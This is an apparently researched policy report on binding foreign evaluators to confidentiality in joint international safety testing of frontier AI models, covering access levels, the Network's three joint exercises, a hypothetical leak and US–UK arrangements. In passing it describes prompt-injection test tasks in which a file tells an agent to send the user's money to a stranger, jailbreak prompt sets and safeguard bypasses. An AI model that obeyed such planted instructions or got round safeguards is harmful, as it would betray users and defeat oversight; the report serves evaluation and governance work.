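# Binding foreign evaluators in joint international testing of frontier AI models

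## Who the foreign evaluators are and what they could disclose

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Testers evaluate one by giving it questions, tasks or staged scenarios and analysing its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes between tests of what a model can do (for example, in hacking or biology), searches for bad behaviour such as lying, and reviews of safety procedures at the developer, the company that built the model. Developers run such tests themselves, but outside testers bring other expertise, and their findings can lead a developer to add safeguards or postpone a release.

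Several governments now have testing bodies, usually called AI safety or security institutes, but the developers of the strongest models are mostly in the United States. When a tester in London or Singapore examines one of their models before its release, the tester learns things that the company has told almost nobody. A foreign evaluator is a person or body that tests a model from, or under the law of, a state other than the developer's. The laws of both the evaluator's home state and the developer's state then matter. Whether either state's law can hold the evaluator to a duty of confidentiality depends on who the evaluator is, where they are, and what the developer let them see.

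### The institutes and the Network

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (the UK institute, for short). The US institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

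The US has the leading companies, but its institute has much less money than the UK's. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the gap at almost six to one in funding and more than three to one in staff. Neither institute can require developers to hand over models. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, Transformer notes, and American companies have no legal duty to heed the US one. Developers still hand over models often. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

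On 21 November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the participants as technical organisations. Its founding text is a mission statement, not a treaty, and puts no legal duty on anyone who tests a model. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The Network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in summer 2026. The members have also run joint testing exercises.

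### Levels of access

What an evaluator can leak depends first on how much access to the model the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. A slightly different division, into four levels, is more helpful for questions of secrecy.

The lowest level is black-box access, in which the evaluator types prompts and reads answers through the interface a customer would use, but cannot inspect the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. After release, this access gives the evaluator nothing confidential except their own findings. Before release, it also gives them confidential information about the model, because the public does not know what the model can do, or perhaps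 that it exists.

The next level of access is an interface with the safeguards removed. The developer either supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switches off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, since the evaluator can't see the model's internals. But confidentiality matters much more at this level, because the evaluator now has a working tool that the developer would never sell, and a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack. NIST reports that developers frequently give the US institute models in this state. The term "unreleased model" includes these versions even when the ordinary version is already on sale.

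At the third level the evaluator sees the model's internal workings, including the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes) and the gradients (which measure how its output would change if its parameters changed). The evaluator may also fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. None of this requires a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the evaluator can run any process on the system without copying its parameters.

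The last level is the parameters themselves, or weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of safeguard architecture and known vulnerabilities. They found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, though they relied on public information and acknowledge that actual arrangements may differ. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that many evaluators do receive weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have deep ties to the developer, for example as its employees. A foreign institute therefore most likely holds test results and safeguard details, but no weights.

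Technology can limit what an evaluator is able to disclose. Trask and colleagues describe a test in which Singapore's institute examined a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory. Each side first checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software. The developer then uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test prompts. Neither can read the other's material, and only aggregate scores come out. The scheme assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. In this pilot Google was both the developer and the cloud company, so Singapore's prompts were safe only as long as the chip maker stayed honest. The evaluator never had access to Google's weights, but it did receive the scores, which it could leak.

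### What could leak, and who would suffer

| What the evaluator discloses | Access that reveals it | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and capabilities of an unreleased model | Any access before release | The developer |
| Test results | Any access | The developer; the institute, if it loses access |
| Methods of drawing out dangerous capabilities | Mostly safeguards removed, or fine-tuning | The public; the institute whose tests they are |
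| Weaknesses in safeguards | Safeguards removed, or safeguard documents | The public; the developer, until it fixes them |
| Details of internal design | Internal workings | The developer |
| Weights | A copy of the weights | The developer, its state and the public |

Test results are hard to classify as secret or public. Developers commonly publish some of them on release day, in a report known as a system card, and many evaluators think they should publish more. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a piece in which the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency, except for sensitive material such as chemical, biological or cyber datasets and insights into jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). On that view, evaluators should not keep a bare score secret for ever, and leaking one is wrong because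 it is done too early and without permission. The US institute, however, has stopped publishing its reports, ABC News found, so the Canadian and US governments may disagree about whether a given result was ever meant to be published.

Evaluators could also disclose their testing methods. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked fine-tuning datasets and techniques for getting past a classifier could help people misuse a model. The victims could live in any country and would have no contract with anyone involved. Leaked private test questions can also end up in training data, so that later models score well because they have seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. These questions belong to the institute, which must keep them secret from the developer as well as from others.

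Evaluators can disclose design details without meaning to. Next-word probabilities are enough to work out some features of a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Leaked weights are the worst case. A developer can patch a classifier after a leak but cannot take back a copied model, and whoever has the copy can train it to stop refusing requests.

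A leak by an employee would also hurt the institute, because its access to models depends on goodwill. In October 2026, Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing the Telegraph, reported that the US government had dropped an earlier request that developers not share new models with the UK institute before release. While the request stood, Anthropic had stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A leak could end an institute's access at least as quickly as that request did.

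### Four kinds of foreign evaluator

The most straightforward kind of foreign evaluator is an official of a foreign institute, such as a civil servant in London. Her home state can dismiss her and can prosecute her under its own secrecy laws. It may also protect her from being sued in an American court, because state immunity limits suits against foreign states and, to some extent, their officials.

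A contractor may do the same tests as a civil servant but on different terms. When an institute hires a consultancy and the consultancy sends a specialist, the specialist's duties come from the institute's contract with the consultancy, the consultancy's contract with the specialist, and any parts of the secrecy law that cover people who are not civil servants. The contractor also has a weaker claim to immunity.

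Private testing firms deal directly with the developer, and no government has to be involved. Apollo Research, founded in London, has tested Anthropic's models before release under this arrangement. Such firms sign the developer's terms and have little power to change them. Companies "have all the bargaining power", Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that tests for biological risks, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although at least 20 are often necessary according to the evaluators' own voluntary standard. Depending on developers for access makes a firm a weaker critic, but it probably also makes the firm careful with secrets, since one that leaks may never get access to an unreleased model again.

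The last type of evaluator is the seconded official, whom the home state lends to the developer's state. For example, a British tester might spend a year at NIST in Maryland. She may owe duties to both governments. While she is in Maryland, American police can arrest her like anyone else, unless the two governments have agreed otherwise. After she returns home, she still knows what she learned, but American authorities would find it as hard to enforce the law against her as against her colleagues in London.

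People also move between these roles. One estimate quoted by NPR puts the whole field at a few dozen organisations, and an official can become a consultant within a year. A duty tied only to the job would end when the person leaves it.

### The London leak case

In a hypothetical case, an American developer gives the UK institute access to a new model some weeks before its release. The institute uses an interface to test a version with the safeguards removed, which stays on the developer's servers in the United States. The developer deals with the institute directly, rather than through the US government, under a written agreement with a confidentiality clause.

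One of the institute's employees, a British citizen and civil servant who works in London, takes part in the tests. She has signed nothing with the developer herself. She copies the results, including the model's scores on hacking tasks, and sends them to a reporter in London, who publishes them before the model is released. She passes on no weights, no test prompts and no account of how the testers elicited the hacking skills. Nobody pays her for the disclosure. She owns nothing in the United States and has never worked there.

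### What a state can do about someone abroad

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers: to make rules, to try cases and to enforce the outcomes. People who say that American law "does not apply" in London usually treat these powers as one.

Of a state's legal powers, the power to make rules extends furthest beyond its borders. Congress could make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to disclose confidential test results on an American model. That would be an extraterritorial offence, a crime under a state's law that covers acts outside its territory. Under international law, there should be some link between the state and the act, such as the offender's nationality or harm felt at home, but governments disagree about how strong the link must be. An American company's loss might qualify.

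Trying the case is harder, mostly for practical reasons. An American grand jury could indict the London employee in her absence, but a federal criminal trial cannot begin unless the defendant is present. A civil court can enter a money judgment against someone who never appears, provided it finds that she has a sufficient connection to the place where it sits.

A state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, so it ordinarily cannot enforce its laws there by making arrests, carrying out searches or seizing property. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The same judgment allowed Turkey to prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas that had killed Turkish sailors. Turkey could arrest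 him because his ship had gone on to Constantinople.

The London employee has made no such stop, so American agents cannot arrest her at her desk or search her flat. They can ask Britain to do it, and British officers and courts will then decide under British law. A developer that wins damages in California must likewise persuade an English court to enforce the judgment before it can collect from her savings. She would lose this protection if she took a holiday in Boston, and a testing firm with an American bank account already has assets that American courts can reach.

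## What the Network's three joint exercises tested

The Network's members have tested models together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, mainly to compare testing methods rather than to score the models. In the first two exercises they named the models, which anyone could already download, but in the third they withheld the names. Nothing in the published reports suggests that any of the models was unreleased, so someone who leaked a score would have done far less harm than the employee in the London leak case.

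### The pilot of November 2024

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. In October and November 2024 they tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, and their technical staff met weekly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* lists three public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions): GSM8K (school maths problems), SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension, including unanswerable questions) and MMMLU (knowledge questions in 14 languages). Models of the time already did so well on GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 that the scores would reveal little. The institutes used these two anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a test jointly.

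The institutes found that the same test on the same model could give different scores. On GSM8K, Singapore at first got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. Staff exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how each institute had extracted the final answer from the model's output and what limit it had set on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

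The US, Singapore and the UK deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The US institute wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 82.7%. Singapore and the UK gave only basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5% and 73.3% respectively. Only the US institute ran the language test, in which the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The other seven members gave "input", but the report doesn't specify who contributed what.

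During debugging, the three institutes had to show each other their code and the model's raw output to explain a gap of more than five points. If the model had been unreleased, the same exchange would have spread confidential information about it across three governments.

### February 2025: ten languages and a French test set

The February 2025 exercise had two strands. Singapore and Japan led the one on languages, and the UK led the one on hacking.

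The language strand tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Gemma 2 27B, from Google. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of almost 700 prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The members translated these from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which produced over 6,000 new prompts. Some languages got only part of the set.

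Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. A third language model scored the responses, and institute staff then checked its scores in the languages they knew.

A response counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. One model averaged 85.1% acceptable responses and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, though on privacy they did worse in English. Protections against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. The judge model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9%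 of cases in Japanese. A common mistake was to pass a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

Vij and colleagues name both models but do not disclose which one got which score. But anyone can download the models and the test prompts, rerun the tests and probably work out the answer.

The hacking strand used Mistral Large again. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK institute ran it on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on France's internal benchmark. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The UK ran each item ten times, collecting 800 samples from Cybench (in English and Korean) and 130,000 from the 13,000 prompts in France's benchmark. Members including Australia, the United States, Singapore and the European Commission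 contributed to the analysis, reading the transcripts in Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. The published account does not include scores.

The French benchmark is the closest thing to a secret in the three exercises. France had to give it to the UK, and other members may have seen its questions when they read the transcripts. So at least one institute trusted another with internal test material. The account does not mention whether France attached any conditions or whether the questions stayed private afterwards. The questions also belonged to a government, and a developer might want stricter terms for its own secrets.

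### July 2025: agents, and models without names

In July 2025 the members tested AI agents, which can plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led another on hacking. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third lead, but the joint report does not. The United States did not take part, although the testers used a version of Cybench that its institute had adapted.

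*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages, which now included Hindi but no longer Cantonese or Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Other harmless requests carried a risk the user had not noticed. For example, an agent might have to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, and a harmless one by finishing it safely or, where the request was unclear, by asking the user a question.

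Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These scores are low, but some of the failures came from incompetence. In English, agents did not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, and a refusal or a failed tool call could count as a fail. Each result also came from a single run, and with 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

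The exercise used two judge models, and both were less reliable than the one used in February 2025. Model C disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges usually erred by being too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign.

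As long as automated judges miss this much, people who speak each language have to read the outputs, which increases the number of people who could leak. Newer judge models may do better, since the ones used here date from mid-2025 or earlier.

The members split up the rest of the work. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations. South Korea also tested whether temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output) affected Model A's safety, and found no significant effect.

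In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran Models E and F on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the AI Office as one of three members that ran these tests. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, because Cybench was much harder than Intercode. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

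None of the July 2025 models has a public name. The table shows what the reports disclose about each model in the three exercises.

| Exercise | Model and use | Publicly available? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, as a download |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Yes, as downloads |
| February 2025, hacking | Mistral Large | Yes, as a download |
| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Model A, a closed-weight agent | Probably, but unconfirmed |
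| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Model B, an open-weight agent | Yes, by its description |
| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Model C, a closed-weight judge | Probably, but unconfirmed |
| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Model D, an open-weight judge | Yes, by its description |
| July 2025, hacking | Models E and F, described as open-source | Yes, by their description |
| July 2025, South Korean variations | Six further open-weight models | Yes, by their description |
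| July 2025, French variation | One model that France hosted itself | Not stated |

Models A and C are the doubtful cases, because a closed-weight model can be either on sale or unreleased. Two details suggest they were ordinary products, though neither is proof. Seah and colleagues cite the developer's own statements about each model's languages, as one would for a product with public documentation. South Korea also used both models in its own runs, which would be easy with a commercial interface and much harder with an unreleased model.

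Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F, while UK AISI reports that they made Model F worse and hardly affected Model E. One of these accounts must be wrong. Both models are apparently free to download, but outsiders can't rerun the test to check because the models' names were withheld.

### Who ran the models and who only saw results

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did. It has one record for each member in each exercise, for a total of 29 rather than 30 because the United States missed the July 2025 exercise. Each record shows whether the institute helped design the tests, whether it ran models itself, and whether it worked only on results from the lead institute.

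The records of the three exercises show that institutes ran models in 13 cases and worked only on the lead's results in seven. Another nine cases are unclear. Seven of these involve members that the pilot report does not name. The other two involve the United States and the AI Office, which gave input on the hacking analysis in February 2025, but the records don't show how they had access. Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, Australia in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the AI Office in one each.

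Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs. In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money can't fully explain why neither country has recorded runs. Adan and colleagues warn that the reports may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, and may omit roles that members did play. They also can't tell whether Canada and Kenya chose to let others run the models.

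Adan and colleagues are concerned with independence because an institute that can't run a model can't repeat a test or decide what to test next. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the work and have the right to publish separately. This has few drawbacks for models that anyone can download, but the developer of an unreleased model would probably want only one institute to have access, few people to see the results, and no separate publication.

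Running everything through a lead institute would also solve only part of the developer's problem. Fewer people would have access to a version without safeguards, but the institutes checking the scores would still see the outputs. The employee in the London leak case passed on only results, and someone in Ottawa or Nairobi working from the lead's results could do the same. The July 2025 report names 70 contributors from nine members. If the model had been secret, its developer would have had to rely on 70 people under many different legal systems to keep it secret.

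### Shared methods, untested secrecy

The exercises are good evidence that institutes can share testing methods. The institutes agreed on common software, found errors in each other's work and divided large jobs among several countries. In February 2025 they agreed on the prompting strategy for the hacking tests in advance, so they had less to reconcile than in the pilot.

The three exercises provide hardly any evidence about whether the institutes can keep secrets. No leak from them has become public, but there was little to leak, and seeing the scores early had little value when anyone could download the models and test them. A test of secrecy would need an unreleased model, or a private set of questions that someone checked for leaks afterwards. The UK and US institutes have tested unreleased models together, but outside the Network's exercises.

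The institutes don't appear to have published any confidentiality terms for the joint exercises. Adan and colleagues found no public statement of how long Kenya's access lasted, or of any right for Kenya to reuse the datasets and tools it helped build. In the February 2025 report, the Canadian institute says it translated prompts with Microsoft's Bing Translator inside Excel to keep the data secure, but this choice of software put no duty on anyone. The members may have had private agreements, or may have decided that agreements were unnecessary for public models.

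The Network has apparently run no joint exercise since July 2025 that could fill the gap. Adan and colleagues included every exercise published by October 2026 and found only these three. The Network has instead concentrated on the science of evaluation (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). At its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, hosted by the US institute, it discussed automated evaluations (NIST, 2026). In 2026 it issued best practice guidance (UK AISI, 2026), which members could agree on without having to trust each other with secrets.

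### What Thurnherr would share with the Network

Before the Network had done much testing, Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposed a way to decide what its best-informed members should share. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that sharing helps institutes agree on risks, trust each other and avoid repeating work. She also warns that developers may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets too widely, and that leaks may help rival states or criminals.

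Thurnherr proposes that once an institute decides information would be useful to others, it should ask whether the information could include sensitive research or company secrets, and whether a leak could harm national security. The institute would then use the answers to place the information in one of three tiers.

| Tier | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share by default | Evaluation and risk management standards; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on running an institute |
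| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Detailed testing methods; early research; risk forecasts; results on released models, including results from before release |
| "High Trust" | Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with a close ally | Pre-release results before release; access to unreleased models; weights and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

Her "No Brainers" have held up well. Members shared Inspect, Moonshot, annotation guides and code with each other, and much of this material is also public.

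The "Gray Area" now looks too broad. It includes results on models already on sale, because sharing them might annoy a developer, yet the Network has published such results. In the pilot it published the model's name with its scores, and in the 2025 exercises it withheld the models' names or concealed which score belonged to which model. The same tier also covers detailed testing methods, including ways to draw out dangerous capabilities. A leaked method does far more damage than a leaked score for a public model. Methods for eliciting hacking or biological skills probably belong under "High Trust", at least while they still work on current models. Thurnherr recommends splitting her categories more finely.

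The joint exercises did not test the "High Trust" tier, since the Network shared nothing of that kind in them. Thurnherr allowed for sharing with a trusted ally, which is roughly how the UK and US institutes have handled unreleased models.

Thurnherr's assumptions about who holds the information have held up less well. She treats the UK and US institutes as both having privileged access and each deciding what to share with the rest of the Network. The United States has since stayed out of the July 2025 exercise and, for a time, tried to keep new models from the UK institute. While it did so, the UK's position was closer to the other members' than to the United States'. Thurnherr expected such changes and warned that her framework would need frequent revision.

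Information can also move between her tiers. The scores in the London leak case are "High Trust" before the model's release and drop into the "Gray Area" on release day, when the developer may publish them. A duty to keep test results secret could therefore end on release, but a duty covering elicitation methods would have to last longer.

Even a better set of tiers would not have stopped the employee. Thurnherr's framework helps an institute decide whether to send information to other institutes, but the London institute made no such decision. The employee already had the scores because she had helped run the tests.

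## How the US–UK partnership handles unreleased models

The UK and US institutes work together on unreleased models under a memorandum of understanding that the two governments signed on 1 April 2024. Under the memorandum, they share information subject to national law and to contracts, including those with developers. In 2026 the US government intervened twice to limit who abroad could use new American models, and the second intervention directly concerned the UK institute.

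### The memorandum of April 2024

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed the memorandum. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short public summary of the memorandum, mostly lists things the institutes "intend" to do. Governments use that word for political commitments that no court will enforce, so the memorandum is almost certainly not legally binding.

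The institutes intend to build an interoperable programme of safety research, in which each could use the other's tools and results, and to do technical research together. They also intend to develop shared methods, infrastructure and processes for evaluations. The mismatched scores in the Network's pilot later showed why these were necessary.

The memorandum's only testing target is at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. The summary does not mention unreleased models, so the institutes went beyond their published commitments when they tested two of them later that year.

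The institutes would also "explore" staff exchanges. A British tester on such an exchange would be a seconded official, and the summary does not cover what she may tell her colleagues on her return. The two governments committed to form similar partnerships with other countries and work with them on standards for safety testing.

### What the word "contracts" does

The information-sharing clause matters most for secrecy. Under it, the institutes intend to share information across all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The American press release promised that the countries would share vital information about the capabilities and risks of AI models but left out this condition.

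The memorandum covers only the sharing that contracts allow, so a developer can use its contract to veto sharing. Suppose the contract in the London leak case lets only the UK institute's staff see the results, and the US institute asks for the hacking scores. The UK institute has to refuse, and its refusal is consistent with the memorandum. If the contract names the US institute as a permitted recipient, the UK institute can send the scores. A general confidentiality clause that doesn't mention partner institutes probably prevents sharing too, so an institute that wants to share should get permission before it starts testing.

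If the UK institute finds a way around a model's safeguards and its contract forbids sharing it, the US institute may spend weeks looking for the same weakness, or miss it. The argument for such a restriction is Thurnherr's worry that developers may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too widely.

The summary doesn't specify which contracts count. Agreements with developers are the obvious ones, but an institute also signs contracts with consultancies, cloud providers and firms that write test questions, and any of these could restrict sharing. The phrase "national laws and regulations" is just as broad. It covers secrecy law and also export controls, which the US government used against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

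The clause lets the UK institute send the scores to the US institute when the law and the contract allow, but the summary mentions no duty on the US institute to keep them secret. A careful developer would fill this gap with a flow-down term, which requires each institute to impose the same duty of confidentiality on anyone it shares information with. It is not publicly known whether the developers' agreements contain such a term.

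### The joint tests of late 2024

In August 2024 the US institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It also said it would work closely with the UK institute when giving the companies feedback. Both developers therefore knew from the start that the two institutes expected to share their findings.

The institutes first tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Before the release, they examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with earlier models. On a public set of 40 hacking challenges, the US institute measured a success rate of 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks it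 tried got past the built-in safeguards.

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 next, in December. This time they covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of the hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved.

The institutes published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and their report on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release. They named the models, gave scores, described their methods and warned that they had worked with limited time and resources. They did not publish the agreements under which the developers had given them access.

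The employee in the London leak case discloses the same kind of information that these reports contained. In 2024 the institutes kept scores on hacking tests secret until a few weeks after a model's release, then published them. A confidentiality duty modelled on that practice would cover scores only until a few weeks after release.

### Testing since then

Much of the later work looks more parallel than joint, with both institutes testing the same developer's systems but not necessarily sharing their findings. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages. OpenAI reported the same month that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the UK institute had tested OpenAI's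 safeguards against biological misuse.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it kept from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, completing it in three of ten attempts.

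Both governments also tested Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of the next Mythos model, before its launch in June 2026. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The statement does not mention whether the two governments shared their results with each other.

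### The chain of obligations

In the London leak case, a duty of confidentiality has to pass from the developer to the institute and from the institute to its employee. If the US institute is involved, there is one more step.

| Link | What connects them | Is the text public? | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and UK institute | Voluntary testing agreement | Apparently not | Unknown |
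| Developer and US institute | Voluntary testing agreement | Apparently not | Unknown |
| US institute and UK institute | Memorandum of April 2024 | Summary only | Almost certainly not |
| UK institute and employee | Terms of employment and UK secrecy law | The law is public; any special undertaking is not | Yes |
| Developer and employee | Nothing, in the London leak case | No text exists | No |

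A voluntary agreement can still be binding. No law makes a developer sign one, but once signed, it may be an enforceable contract or only a statement of intent. The US institute has formal agreements with some companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the institute's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests, is a type of research and development agreement that US law specifically provides for. But Scale was helping to write a chemistry benchmark, so its agreement doesn't show what terms the institute has with OpenAI or Anthropic.

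After the London leak, the developer could complain to the UK institute, which could discipline the employee. The developer has no contract with her, but if the agreement is a contract, it might have a legal claim against the institute. Enforcing that claim would be a separate problem.

The case would be harder if she had leaked scores that the US institute had measured and sent to London. The developer's agreement would then be with the US institute, which would have shared the scores under a memorandum that courts are unlikely to enforce. The US institute could stop sending results, but it would struggle to claim that London had broken a legally binding promise.

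A developer could shorten the chain by asking each tester to sign a confidentiality undertaking directly with it. This would be awkward for a civil servant, who would owe a personal duty to a company whose product she is supposed to judge. The institute might prefer to take responsibility for its own staff and let the developer approve a list of testers.

Some of the secrecy around testing depends on informal promises. When The New York Times reported that four experts at the UK institute had got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, it agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

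### Classified testing and the June export ban

In May 2026, the US institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and the White House's AI Action Plan. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five companies take part voluntarily, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

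The agreements allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other US agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. More American officials may therefore see a model's results, while British officials may find it harder to get them.

Classification also changes who can agree to share results. A developer can waive a confidentiality term in its own contract, but it cannot declassify the government's findings. If the US institute classifies a result, it can send that result to the UK only under the two governments' arrangements for exchanging classified information, even if the developer consents. The share of the institute's testing done in classified settings is not public.

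On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable 5, which Anthropic considered minor. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm.

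A rule based on nationality is poorly suited to an international testing team. Xander Davies, an American, leads the UK institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. As Anthropic described the order, it barred his British colleagues but did not clearly bar him. The distinction had no practical effect because Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

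Four days later a British minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had tested both models before their release. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she added that the models were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. She did not say whether the institute still had access to them.

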